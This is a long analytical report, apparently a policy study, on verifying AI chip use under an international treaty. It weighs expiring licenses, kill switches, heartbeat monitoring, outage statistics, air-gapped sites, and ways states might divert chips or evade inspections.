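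If an extension takes two signatures out of three, State B can't do this alone. But A and C can threaten to let the current rules expire unless State B gives them what they want, though they would lose their own chips too. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that refuses to sign two conflicting versions. A single approver could then grant extensions, but not secretly. They leave the details to further research.

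They also consider replacing unanimous approval with a vote. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, the holders of seven votes could outvote a state with three and pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly in that state. The harm would then no longer fall on everyone, so major states would probably insist on a veto. But with a veto, the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be.

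Another option is to let owners refuse updates. They would then install only those that gave them more freedom, so the rules could loosen over time but never tighten. Nobody could use a later update to coerce owners, but nobody could make them fix a security flaw either.

### A fallback that keeps some chips working

The flexHEG reports also propose a gentler response to expired rules, in which a device would revert to a stricter "baseline ruleset" instead of locking down. No later update could take this ruleset away, and Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset might allow any computation on a small cluster with limited network connections. It might also permanently allow certain approved work, such as running AI models that the authorities have confirmed to be safe.

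In the fishing dispute, State B's hospitals and banks could keep using approved models after the license server stopped responding. State A could block a new frontier training run, but it could no longer threaten to shut down all of State B's chips. A baseline would also make voting more acceptable, since an outvoted state could reject the new rules and still use its chips for many purposes.

The baseline weakens the penalty for cheating. A state that broke the treaty could still do everything the baseline allowed, which might include running AI systems that help with AI research. Small clusters could also still be used to train small models, which may become dangerous as training methods improve. A more generous baseline would better protect innocent states, but it would weaken the penalty further.

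Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of flexHEG, and they doubt that major states would accept being barred from frontier research indefinitely. An early treaty would therefore probably have to do without a baseline, the safeguard that limits coercion most.

### A new target for attackers

Reber's other main objection is that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compares it to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 project of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that offered strong encryption but gave the government a way to read the messages. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and the government's access made people trust it less.

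The comparison with the Clipper Chip fits some designs better than others. The Clipper Chip gave the government access to secrets, but the security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design hold none. An attacker might stop the chip but couldn't use the blocks to read its data. A flexHEG guarantee processor is a more tempting target because it has access to all the information and instructions entering and leaving the chip. A hidden flaw in it could expose a company's AI model or a government's secrets.

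Reber also objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. The flexHEG designers would make the whole design public so anyone could look for backdoors. They would also keep the mechanism that disables a tampered chip separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. These measures address secrecy but not Reber's point about single points of failure. A license system with a public design can still fail everywhere at once if someone steals or destroys its signing keys or takes its servers offline.

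Publishing the design may not satisfy a suspicious state, either. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards, and they think such weaknesses might be even harder to find in a chip's physical defenses. They suggest that rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device. The device would lock down if the two processors' outputs differed, so State A could trust it without trusting State B's processor. But either state could sabotage the chip by hiding a flaw that made its own processor give a wrong answer on command, triggering the lockdown.

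### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

Castro argues that on-chip controls would add nothing of value for customers, who would therefore turn to foreign suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that rushed requirements could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies". If customers left, the authority could no longer monitor them. The first to leave would probably include those with the most to hide, so the loss could matter more than their share of the world's chips suggests.

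How many customers would leave depends on what else they could buy. After the H20 summons, Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics called Nvidia's chips "dispensable for China" (The Decoder's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia's H20 chips*). At about the same time, Transformer judged that Huawei was still far behind American companies in quality and scale. China can order its companies to accept worse chips for the sake of independence, but a cloud company in Malaysia that has to compete on price and speed has much less reason to accept them.

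The evidence from 2026 counts against a mass departure of buyers, at least over reporting. Some buyers evidently accept tracking in order to get the best chips. Richard Rudometkin, the supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US export rules were "another hurdle" and risked vilifying an entire region, but he was willing to adopt Nvidia's software. Six companies wrote to congressional leaders in June to support the Chip Security Act, arguing that verification would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" (NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*).

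A company that tolerates its supplier knowing where its chips are might still refuse to let that supplier's government switch them off. Nobody has yet tried to sell large numbers of AI chips with expiring licenses, so this part of the critics' argument is untested.

The argument is strongest against rules that the United States imposes alone. If a treaty covered every country able to make AI chips, buyers would have no new chips to switch to that work without a license. Until such a treaty exists, any chipmaking country that hasn't adopted the rules could sell such chips to customers who dislike them.

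### Which objections apply to heartbeats

A verifier that only receives heartbeats can't stop State B's chips over a fishing dispute. It could falsely accuse State B of hiding something, but other states could ask for evidence before they acted. Aarne and Petrie note that under such an agreement, a chip's user always knows what the chip is reporting and can refuse to send it. The user may face sanctions for refusing, but the chips keep working.

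Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based on verification alone would probably be more stable than agreements that lock the chips. In their simple model of two rival states, cheating pays if

*U* × (1 − *p*) × *w* > 1,

where *U* is the value a state puts on winning an AI race, compared with a value of 1 for keeping the agreement, *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and *w* is the chance that the first to cheat wins. If *U* is 1.5 and *p* is 10%, cheating pays only if *w* is above 74%. Locks could raise *w*, because a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could race ahead while its rival was still trying to unlock its own. Without locks, the rival could respond as soon as it noticed.

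The result is sensitive to the values chosen. If *U* is 2, cheating is worthwhile once *w* exceeds 56%. Aarne and Petrie also accept that locks would be safer if a cheater could do decisive damage within hours, though in April 2025 they didn't find that scenario very plausible.

The security objection does apply to heartbeats. Hoefer warns that "call home" features could become targets for attack and reveal sensitive locations. An enemy who obtained a full set of check-in records would know which data centers to bomb first. The verifier could reduce this risk by storing less detail, but that would make it harder to investigate why chips stopped reporting.

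Heartbeats also carry some of the same risk of losing customers. The Chinese regulator complained about tracking as well as shutdown, and the US industry opposes a tracking bill even though it requires no kill switch. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that companies have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but that a government mandate would make American technology look like an instrument of the US government.

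Buyers may also fear that accepting chips with heartbeats today will lead to a license requirement later. A license check like Petrie's 2024 design might arrive as a firmware update. A country could refuse the update, but it would then miss any security fixes included in it, and the verifier might consider the refusal suspicious.

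## How often honest chips would fall silent

A storm or a broken switch can make a chip miss its heartbeats or lose its license, even when no one is cheating or abusing their authority. How often this happens matters to the dispute over whether silence should stop a chip or prompt a phone call. If almost every silence is innocent, only a response that imposes little burden makes sense.

### Dead or just slow

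Computer scientists have studied missing heartbeats for decades, because any large system has to notice when one of its machines fails. Chandra and Toueg set out much of the theory in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996). They consider a network with no upper limit on how long a message can take. You can't prove that a silent machine in such a network has crashed, however long you wait, because it may only be "very slow". A failure detector, a program that watches for crashes, therefore has to guess whether a silent machine has crashed.

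Chandra and Toueg judge failure detectors by two properties. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every machine that has crashed, and accuracy limits how often it suspects machines that are working. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a detector can be complete by suspecting every machine or accurate by suspecting none.

They also describe a simple detector that works in many real networks:

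1. Every machine regularly sends a message saying that it is alive.
2. If a message doesn't arrive in time, the receiver puts the sender on a list of suspects.
3. If a message arrives later, the receiver takes the sender off the list and gives it more time in future.

A treaty verifier shouldn't copy the third step unchanged. The theory is about machines that crash by accident, but a data center operator could deliberately disconnect its chips for a few hours every month, blame a faulty router and get a longer deadline each time. The treaty would have to cap the deadline.

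Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, proposed measuring how fast a detector notices real failures and how well it avoids false ones. A shorter timeout improves the first and worsens the second. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, avoid choosing a single timeout. Their detector reports a level of suspicion that rises as the silence continues:

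ϕ = −log₁₀(*P*),

where *P* is the chance, judging by recent heartbeats, that a working machine's next heartbeat would take longer than this to arrive. If *P* is 10%, ϕ is 1. If *P* is 0.1%, ϕ is 3. A ϕ of 3 doesn't mean that the machine has a 99.9% chance of having failed, because that also depends on how common failures are.

In a week-long test of the detector, a computer in Switzerland sent about ten heartbeats a second to one in Japan. Neither computer failed, so every suspicion was a false alarm. Of 5.8 million heartbeats, 0.4% never arrived. There were 48 runs of more than 25 consecutive losses, and the longest lasted almost two minutes. If the losses had been independent, there would probably not have been even one run of three. The formula for *P* assumes that the gaps between heartbeats follow a bell curve. Under that assumption the two-minute gap was practically impossible, because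 it was more than 1,000 standard deviations from the average.

### Broken chips, servers and switches

Large AI clusters break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). That is about one every three hours. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues give newer figures from Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). A job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and they estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes.

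At these rates, our 10,000-chip data center, with eight chips in each server, would have between three and eight interruptions a day. But a fault that stops a training run doesn't always silence a chip. The most common cause in Meta's newer data was faulty chip memory, and a chip with a memory fault might still be able to sign a nonce. Maintenance, reboots, operating system crashes, and switch or cable faults are more likely to silence a whole server, and together they caused 23% of the interruptions. At our data center, that would be roughly one or two servers a day. Servers that the operator removes for repair would add to the total.

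Repairs can take a long time. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found 2–5% of its hardware failed each month, and that many of the failures needed vendor repair. At those rates, 200 to 500 of our 10,000 chips would break every month. If each repair took two weeks, 100 to 250 chips would be silent at any given time simply because they were broken.

Faults also cluster. *AIReSim* (2026) notes that some defects make the same servers crash repeatedly. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers. A failed switch can disconnect every server in its rack. At Alibaba, 0.051% of rack switches crashed or had critical errors each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, if our data center has 300 racks, a rack switch would fail about every six months. Alibaba connects each server to two switches so that a single failure doesn't cut it off.

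Some problems delay messages without stopping them. *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion inside clusters last 72 minutes on average. If heartbeats used the same network, a chip might miss an hourly deadline, but it could easily meet a daily one by trying again later.

### Buildings, cables and countries

Half of data center operators had an outage with some impact in the past three years, down from 74% in a 2020 survey, according to *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a report by the data center advisory group Uptime Institute (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026). If outages happen at random, each operator has one about every four years on average. Power failures were the leading cause. The rate per site may be lower because many operators run several sites, but the survey doesn't count every connection lost outside the building.

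AI data centers may be less reliable. Some operators built large training sites quickly in the style of cryptocurrency mines, with less backup equipment than usual. Uptime says nobody yet understands well how often these sites fail or why.

Uptime also tracks outages that become public. Damage to fiber and other cables was the leading cause in 2025, at more than twice its long-term average. Operators resolved 55% of the year's 122 public outages within 12 hours, but the share lasting over 48 hours rose for the second year in a row, partly because broken cables have to be repaired on site. Uptime warns that its public data overrepresents large, visible failures and is mainly useful for spotting trends.

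Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, saw more than 180 internet disruptions in 2025 (Tarre, *Cloudflare reports Q4 fall in shutdowns amid outages*, 2026). The causes are hard to predict. Cloudflare's *Online outages* (2025) describes a cable cut by a stray bullet and power cuts caused by a rogue contractor. Its *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026) reports drone strikes on cloud infrastructure in early 2026 and a typhoon that knocked out power across Guam in April.

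Governments also cut connections deliberately. *When repression meets resistance* (2026), from the digital rights group Access Now, counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, 75 of which continued into 2026. That count includes blocks on individual platforms, which wouldn't stop a heartbeat. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* lists only 96 in 14 countries since January 2025. By either count, a verifier can't use the same expected outage rate everywhere, because a week without contact would be very strange in some countries and less so in others.

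### One million chips, checked once a day

Suppose a treaty covers one million chips, and each chip checks in daily and misses 0.1% of its checks for innocent reasons. An alarm for every missed check would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. These numbers are illustrative, though the miss rate is roughly in line with Meta's failure data.

An obvious solution is to wait for several misses in a row. If *N* chips each miss a check with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the expected number of chips whose latest *k* checks have all failed is

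*N* × *p*^*k*.

If the verifier waited for three misses, it would get 1,000,000 × 0.001³ = 0.001 false alarms a day, or one in about 1,000 days. It would wait only two days longer than with one miss and get a million times fewer false alarms.

But the misses aren't independent. A chip that is broken today will probably be broken tomorrow, just as heartbeats between Switzerland and Japan disappeared in long runs. At the lower of IBM's rates, 20,000 of the million chips would fail every month. If just a tenth of those took more than three days to repair, they would set off about 67 alarms a day.

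Cable failures have an even larger effect. Suppose the chips are in 100 data centers of 10,000 chips each, and each data center loses its connection for more than three days once every ten years. There would be ten such outages a year, producing 100,000 chip alarms.

The verifier can avoid most false alarms by counting it as one event when 10,000 chips go silent in the same minute. It can also excuse broken chips if their owner reports them and an inspector can examine them later. That leaves a manageable number of silent sites and some scattered chips whose silence nobody has explained.

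### How likely a silent site is to be cheating

Even a rare alarm can be a weak sign of guilt if cheating is rarer still. Suppose, again for illustration, that a site diverts its chips once in 1,000 site-years, that it has one honest outage a year, and that diversion always causes silence. If *c* is the yearly rate of diversion and *h* is the yearly rate of honest silences, the chance that a silent site is cheating is

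*c* / (*c* + *h*) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 1) ≈ 0.1%.

If the chips stopped themselves at every such silence, they would be punishing an honest site 999 times out of 1,000.

Now suppose the verifier counts only silences of more than a week, and honest ones happen once in 100 site-years. The chance becomes 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%. With 1,000 sites, the verifier would have 11 cases to look into each year instead of 1,001, and one of the 11 would be real. A 9% chance is a strong reason to send inspectors but a weak one to impose sanctions.

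The result depends heavily on how common cheating is, which nobody knows.

| Diversions | Chance that a silent site is cheating, counting all silences | Counting only silences of more than a week |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 site-years | 0.01% | 1% |
| One in 1,000 site-years | 0.1% | 9% |
| One in 100 site-years | 1% | 50% |

More evidence can change the odds quickly. In the middle row, the odds for a silence of more than a week start at one diversion to ten honest outages. Suppose the company running the site's cable finds no fault, and that this would happen in every diversion but only 5% of honest silences. That finding multiplies the odds of diversion by 20, to two to one, or a probability of about 67%. But the host government may own the cable company, which would make the company's report much weaker evidence.

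CSET wants regulators to let companies try different location checks before requiring any particular one. These trials could also improve the data on honest chips by recording how often they miss a check, how long they stay silent, and how many go silent at the same time.

### Using an outage as cover

These calculations treat outages and cheating as unrelated, but a state planning to divert chips would probably wait for an honest outage. If it has 20 data centers and each has one such outage a year, the wait is only 18 days on average. The state could move the chips while engineers repair a cable that really is broken, so checking the cable would support its explanation.

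A state can also cause an outage deliberately. Access Now documented 70 shutdowns in 2025 that coincided with killings, torture or other grave abuses, and it wants international investigators to examine how shutdowns can conceal evidence. Tanzania's government imposed a five-day blackout during an election in October 2025. A blackout like that would stop reports from every data center that depended on the public internet, and the government would have a political explanation unrelated to AI.

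Smaller thefts can be hard to distinguish from ordinary failures. If several hundred chips break in a normal month, an owner could report another 20 as faulty and ship them elsewhere. This is a good reason for the draft treaty's rule that a broken chip counts as working until someone certifies its destruction.

Finally, a state could attack the verifier's server. The verifier would soon identify the cause, but it wouldn't know whether a site had used the outage to disconnect its chips.

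### When the verifier's server goes down

Central servers can fail without an attack. Donnellan and colleagues record two such failures in late 2025. A defect in the system that Amazon's cloud uses to direct traffic disrupted thousands of companies, many for several hours, and a configuration error at Cloudflare caused widespread failures. Cloudflare sells protection against denial-of-service attacks, which stop a service from working by flooding, blocking or withholding it. A verifier that relied on such a company might resist attackers but still go down because of the company's own mistakes.

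Under fail-open rules, no chip stops, but the verifier can't monitor any of them. With expiring licenses, the number of chips that stop depends on how much licensed use they have left. The table assumes Petrie's example license of 6.8 days, chips in constant use and evenly spread renewal dates.

| How long the server is down | Fail open | License with no spare | License with one full spare |
|---|---|---|---|
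| 1 day | All chips run unmonitored | 15% have stopped | None have stopped |
| 3 days | All chips run unmonitored | 44% have stopped | None have stopped |
| 10 days | All chips run unmonitored | All have stopped | 47% have stopped |

Would-be cheaters benefit most if chips fail open, because they can block the server to stop the verifier from monitoring them while their own work continues. Criminals demanding a ransom, or a state that uses less AI than its rivals, would do more damage by blocking the server if chips failed closed. For a chip owner, that attack would have the same effect as an authority withholding licenses.

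Chandra and Toueg mention an old precedent for shutting down machines that fall silent. A system called Isis forced a working machine to crash if others wrongly suspected that it had already crashed. To the software running on Isis, the suspicions always appeared correct, because the system made them true. Chandra and Toueg preferred to let a wrongly suspected machine keep working. Supporters of licenses and supporters of investigation disagree about much the same thing, although a machine in Isis had no reason to pretend to be disconnected.

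Web browsers have faced this choice on a much larger scale. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed file from an issuer that browsers trust. If someone steals the site's secret key, the issuer revokes the certificate. For years, browsers checked for revocation by contacting the issuer's server, and most loaded the page anyway if the server didn't answer. Failing closed would have let one broken server block thousands of honest websites. But failing open made the check almost useless against a capable attacker, because someone who can redirect you to a fake bank site can often also block the query about the bank's certificate.

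Chrome stopped making these queries routinely in 2012 and began relying on a list of important revocations that it downloads in advance. Some issuers have shortened certificate lifetimes. Let's Encrypt, one of the largest, now offers certificates that last about six days, so a stolen one soon becomes useless even if no browser receives notice of the theft. This resembles offline licensing and suggests that expiry can work at a large scale. But a website can get a certificate from another issuer if its usual one goes down, whereas a chip can do the same only if the treaty lets several authorities issue licenses independently.

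### Keeping a connection, or carrying the license by hand

A second channel reduces honest silences. If two connections are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down only 0.01% of the time. Failures of two fiber cables in the same trench aren't independent, because one digger can cut both. A satellite link is a better backup, and it needs little capacity because heartbeats are small.

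Satellites also make deliberate silence harder to excuse, because a broken cable doesn't explain why a working satellite dish has stopped transmitting. A government can still interfere with the signals or ban the equipment, and Access Now counted 14 shutdowns aimed at low-orbit satellite internet in 2025, up from four the year before. But blocking both cable and satellite connections leaves more evidence than cutting a cable.

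For chips that need licenses, Petrie suggests using satellite links or carrying the messages on storage devices if the network fails. With 10,000 security blocks on each chip and 64 bytes per signature, the nonces and licenses for our entire data center would total about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a USB stick.

He also suggests making licenses last for days, to leave time to restore contact. The safety margin depends on when the chip renews. If a license lasts *L* days and the chip renews it every *R* days, the chip can always keep running through an outage of *L* − *R* days, while a cheater can run for at most *L* days after a cutoff. A seven-day license that the authority renews daily gives an honest site at least six days and a cheater at most seven. If the chip renewed only on the last day, an outage just before renewal would leave an honest site almost no time to restore contact.

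A six-day allowance would have covered Tanzania's blackout, and more than half of the public outages in Uptime's data ended within 12 hours. It wouldn't cover the longest shutdowns. It also wouldn't help after a storm that cut off both power and communications if the chips used Petrie's security blocks, which need fresh licenses after a power cut.

### Responding in steps

Verifiers can move from trusting a site to punishing it in stages. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a master computer that hands out jobs to other machines. At a low level of suspicion that a machine has crashed, the master stops sending it new jobs. At a higher level, it gives the machine's unfinished jobs to others. It removes the machine from its list only when a crash is nearly certain.

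A treaty could do something similar. The verifier might call the operator on the first day of silence and send an inspector on the third. Chips could slow down or restrict the links between them after a week, and stop after two. The early steps would burden an honest operator very little. The later ones would have to be built into the chip's license so that they work without a connection.

The harm from slowing or stopping chips by mistake depends on what has failed. In a network partition, a break that leaves working machines unable to reach each other, a commercial data center may already be cut off from its customers, in which case stopping its chips does little further harm except to lawful training runs and people on site who rely on the chips. If only the verifier's server fails, every data center is still serving its customers, and shutting them all down would be a disaster. The grace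 period should therefore be longer when many unrelated sites go silent together. But an attacker could then gain time at one site by taking down the server, so the treaty would need to limit the extension and require several servers run by different parties.

### Making unexplained silence a breach

A treaty could also make unexplained silence a violation in itself. States would then have a strong reason to pay for a second cable, and the verifier wouldn't have to prove where the chips had gone. But if the rule applied to every missed heartbeat, states in the example with 1,000 sites would be held in violation about 1,000 times a year when they had done nothing wrong.

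A better rule, which Baker and colleagues raise as an option, would treat only a refusal to cooperate as a breach. After a set number of days, the host would have to explain the silence and let inspectors in. An honest government could do this even while its cable was still broken.

War is the main difficulty with this rule. Conflict was the leading cause of the internet shutdowns that Access Now recorded in 2025, accounting for 125 in 14 countries. Inspectors may also be unable to reach a data center under fire. Outsiders imposed 18 of the year's shutdowns from across a border. If silence automatically put the host in breach, a hostile neighbor could cut the host's connection and then accuse it of cheating. The treaty would have to extend the deadline when an outsider was responsible, and the verifier would have to decide who was responsible while the chips were still out of contact.

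## Whether air-gapped chips can be checked

Some data centers are air-gapped, meaning they are deliberately separated from all outside networks. Military and intelligence agencies use air gaps to keep foreign hackers away from classified data. An AI developer might use one to protect a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. TechNet, a US technology trade association, objects to compulsory chip tracking partly because data centers often operate in air-gapped or otherwise secure environments. Chips at an air-gapped site send no heartbeats to the outside even when everything is in order, so a verifier can't infer anything from the absence of heartbeats.

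A treaty could exempt air-gapped sites, but they are where a rival most fears cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any place with enough capacity to violate an agreement must be under control. By that test, a treaty could exempt a rack of 16 chips but not a military data center with 10,000. A government could also relabel an ordinary data center as military to get the exemption. Satellites can reliably spot sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, so a rival would probably know that a large exempt site existed, but it wouldn't know what the chips there were doing.

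The Chip Security Act mostly avoids this problem. Huizenga's (2026) version, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, does not direct the Commerce Department to cover chips inside the United States, so it would not affect American military data centers there. For chips abroad, CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* presents the bill's option of periodic audits as protection for air-gapped data centers. Rival states couldn't exempt their own territory in the same way, because each would want to check the other's most secret sites.

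### An early argument about air gaps

The dispute over air gaps is older than the detailed licensing designs. In the LessWrong post *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, porby (2023) proposed that AI chips should "brick themselves", or become useless, unless a regulator regularly sent them a green light. A commenter objected that this would disable any large scientific computer or AI system that needed an air gap to protect personal data, trade secrets or classified information, and would give whoever controlled the green light a kill switch over critical infrastructure. The commenter thought both effects would severely damage national security.

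porby replied that the chip doesn't need to contact anyone. It only needs a small cryptographic token, which someone can bring into the site, and a site that couldn't accept even a token could have "a separate regulatory path". Another commenter saw no problem at all. The regulator could sign a file stating a chip's ID and how long its license lasts, and a license server inside the air-gapped network could check the file.

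These replies answer the first objection. Al Ramiah and colleagues also say that offline licensing can work across an air gap. The replies don't remove the kill switch, though porby assumed that each country would control the green light for its own chips. The separate path is also a weakness, because it becomes an exemption unless it includes checks of its own. porby was mainly thinking of law-abiding companies and accepted that the scheme would not stop an extremely capable hostile owner, which is the kind of owner a treaty between rivals has to deal with.

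### Carrying licenses in by hand

The simplest method uses Petrie's 2024 firmware design, in which a license names a chip but contains no nonce:

1. The owner collects the chips' device IDs and sends them to the authority, by email or through a web portal.
2. The authority decides whether the owner may use the chips and signs a batch of licenses.
3. A courier carries the batch into the site on a storage device.
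4. Each chip checks its license and loads it.

With Petrie's 6.8-day example license, the courier would have to come about once a week, or less often if the chips held spare licenses. The authority would learn only how many chips the site has and, from how fast they use up licenses, how busy they are, though some governments would consider even that secret. The owner would also risk letting in malicious software, which a USB stick can carry across an air gap.

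The authority would still need inspections to learn whether any chips had left the building.

A license server inside the site would save the courier some trips. The authority could deliver a three-month supply, and the server could give each chip one license a week without sending anything out of the site. But a government that controls the building could take the whole supply from the server on the first day. The chips could then run for three months after a cutoff, unless each license had a start date and each chip had a clock that the owner couldn't change. A server that signed licenses itself would be even riskier, because the host could try to extract its signing key.

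### What could leave with a nonce

With Petrie's 2025 security blocks, each license must match a fresh nonce, so a courier has to carry the nonces to the authority and bring the signed licenses back before the current allowance runs out. The trip might take a day or two, and the chips can keep working in the meantime. But after a power cut, the whole site would have to wait for the courier.

Petrie warns that this output, about 10 kilobytes per exchange by his estimate, may raise concerns about smuggled data, "especially for airgapped datacenters". Encrypted data looks random, as a nonce is supposed to. If someone had sabotaged the chip's design, its nonces could therefore contain stolen secrets, and a guard who examined the storage device would see nothing wrong.

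An intelligence agency has much more to fear from this leak than a company guarding its model weights. At 10 kilobytes per chip, our 10,000 chips would send out 100 megabytes per exchange. The weights of Llama 3 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so stealing them through weekly exchanges would take more than 150 years. With 10,000 security blocks per chip, the nonces would total 1.6 gigabytes per exchange, and the theft would take about ten years. But an encryption key fits into 32 bytes, and 100 megabytes can hold tens of thousands of pages of text.

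Petrie's variant without random nonces could close the leak. Since each nonce is just a block ID and a license count, the owner can predict every byte that should be on the storage device and block anything else. If the authority kept its own count, it could work out the next nonce, and no data would have to leave the site. However, unloaded licenses would still work after a theft.

### Links that run one way

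A one-way link is faster than a courier. It could be a fiber cable with only a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so data can't travel back. A link into the air-gapped site could deliver licenses in seconds without leaking anything, but the verifier would get no reports.

A one-way link out of the site could carry heartbeats, and the verifier would notice silence as quickly as it would at a connected site. Since no nonce could reach the chips, they would have to sign the time or a counter instead. But the operator of a site that exists to keep secrets in has good reason to refuse such a link. If 10,000 chips each sent a 64-byte signature every hour, about 15 megabytes would leave every day, and a sabotaged chip might hide data in its signatures. Baker and colleagues see a similar danger in a cluster's ordinary traffic, where someone could hide a model or data in harmless-looking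 inputs and outputs.

A checking device inside the site could reduce the traffic to almost nothing:

1. Inspectors load the device with a list of the chips' public keys.
2. The device sends each chip a nonce and checks the signed answer against the list.
3. It sends out only a short signed result, such as "9,962 of 10,000 answered".

A message that short can reveal few secrets, but the verifier has to trust a device that the host can attack between visits. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is secure enough for verification because nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Here, an attacker would need to defeat only one device to falsify the results for 10,000 chips, so that device would need better protection than a tamper-evident enclosure.

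If the host won't allow any outward link, inspectors can bring the key list and run the same check at each visit. They would learn the result, along with anything they saw on the way in.

### Foster's roll call

Foster proposes that a trusted device in the data center check which chips are present by sending each one a challenge to sign. If the reply arrives in under 10 microseconds, the chip is at most about a mile away. Timing over the internet is much less precise. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used it to narrow one chip's location to 79 km and the location of another, which was farther from the nearest landmark, to 298 km.

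At 10 microseconds per chip, a roll call of 10,000 chips would take a tenth of a second. But that deadline leaves a chip almost no time to compute its signature. If signing took a millisecond, the verifier would have to subtract that from the response time, and an owner who found a way to sign faster could use the time saved to keep the chip up to 150 km away.

Foster thinks a securely locked iPhone plugged into the data center's network could check the chips' location, with satellites confirming the phone's position. A classified site is unlikely to admit a phone that communicates with satellites. Inspectors could instead install a sealed device with no radio, fixed to the floor, and read its records at their next visit. The host would still worry about connecting a foreign device to its internal network. The records would show that the chips, or at least their keys, had stayed in the building,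 but not what the chips had been computing.

### Audits and returned chips

Inspectors who look only at labels can make mistakes. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to IAPS, the men allegedly replaced equipment they had already shipped with replica servers that didn't work but had copied serial numbers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. IAPS therefore recommends checking the identity of everyone who guides the inspectors and testing whether the equipment works. It adds that a signed answer from a running chip would be stronger evidence than a serial number.

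Audits are also expensive. CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed pings did (Tavenner (2026) interviews one of the researchers in *Should We Track AI Chips?*). An air-gapped site can't answer pings from outside, so it would need more of the inspectors' time than a connected one.

IAPS also proposes a check that doesn't require a visit. The verifier picks chips at random from its registry, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby embassy or similar office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from abroad in time. If 1% of the chips were missing and the verifier asked for 10 a month, it would have about a 10% chance of picking a missing one in the first month and a 70% chance within a year.

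IAPS rates this method as highly effective, but CSET considers mail-in inspections not secure enough. Owners could send replicas or swap serial numbers, so the embassy's staff would need training and equipment to test the chips. A military site may also refuse to release a chip that has handled secret data. A government that uses its chips for forbidden training without moving them can still return every chip the verifier requests.

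### Silence between visits

A verifier can notice missing heartbeats from a connected data center within minutes or hours. If a site is air-gapped and has no outward link, the verifier must wait at least until the next visit or license renewal to detect a problem. If inspectors come every 30 days, a government that starts a forbidden training run just after they leave has almost a month before the next inspection.

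Unannounced visits help less than one might expect. If there is a 1 in 30 chance of a visit each day, the chance that a three-day run escapes them all is

(29/30)³ ≈ 90%.

Even with a 1 in 7 chance each day, it is 63%. If inspectors arrive after the run has finished, they may find every chip in place and doing lawful work.

The site therefore needs records that last until the next visit. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could store signed certificates of their work. If the verifier knows the number of chips and the owner says they have been running almost continuously, the owner must hand over all the certificates to account for all the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record the cluster's network traffic for later checks, so the verifier would depend less on the chips.

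The accounts would have to be very accurate. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. By the draft treaty's figures, a banned training run could use all 10,000 chips for 28 hours. That is 280,000 chip-hours, or 3.9% of the total. If 100 to 250 chips are broken at any given time, genuine repairs already account for 1% to 2.5% of the total. A government could hide much of a banned run by exaggerating its repairs, so inspectors would also need to examine the chips reported as broken.

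Shorter licenses reduce the detection delay only if the owner has to supply evidence to renew them. Otherwise, a government could keep getting licenses for chips doing forbidden work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that licenses could be renewed only after auditors have received evidence that the owner followed the rules. With weekly licenses, the owner would then have to supply evidence every week, or the chips would stop automatically.

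### When the host refuses entry

Some methods still work if a host state turns inspectors away from a secret site. The intervals below are rough estimates, except for the deadline that IAPS proposes for returned chips.

| Method | Shortest practical interval | If the host refuses entry |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses requested by device ID | About a week | The authority can stop signing |
| License server on site | Until its supply runs out | Chips keep running until then |
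| Nonces out, licenses back | A few days | The authority can stop signing |
| Outward one-way link | Minutes | Reports continue until the host cuts the link |
| Roll call with a sealed device | Seconds to record, weeks to read | Nobody can collect the records |
| Returned chips | 24 to 48 hours | Still works if the host delivers the chips |
| Audit or key check by inspectors | Weeks | Stops |

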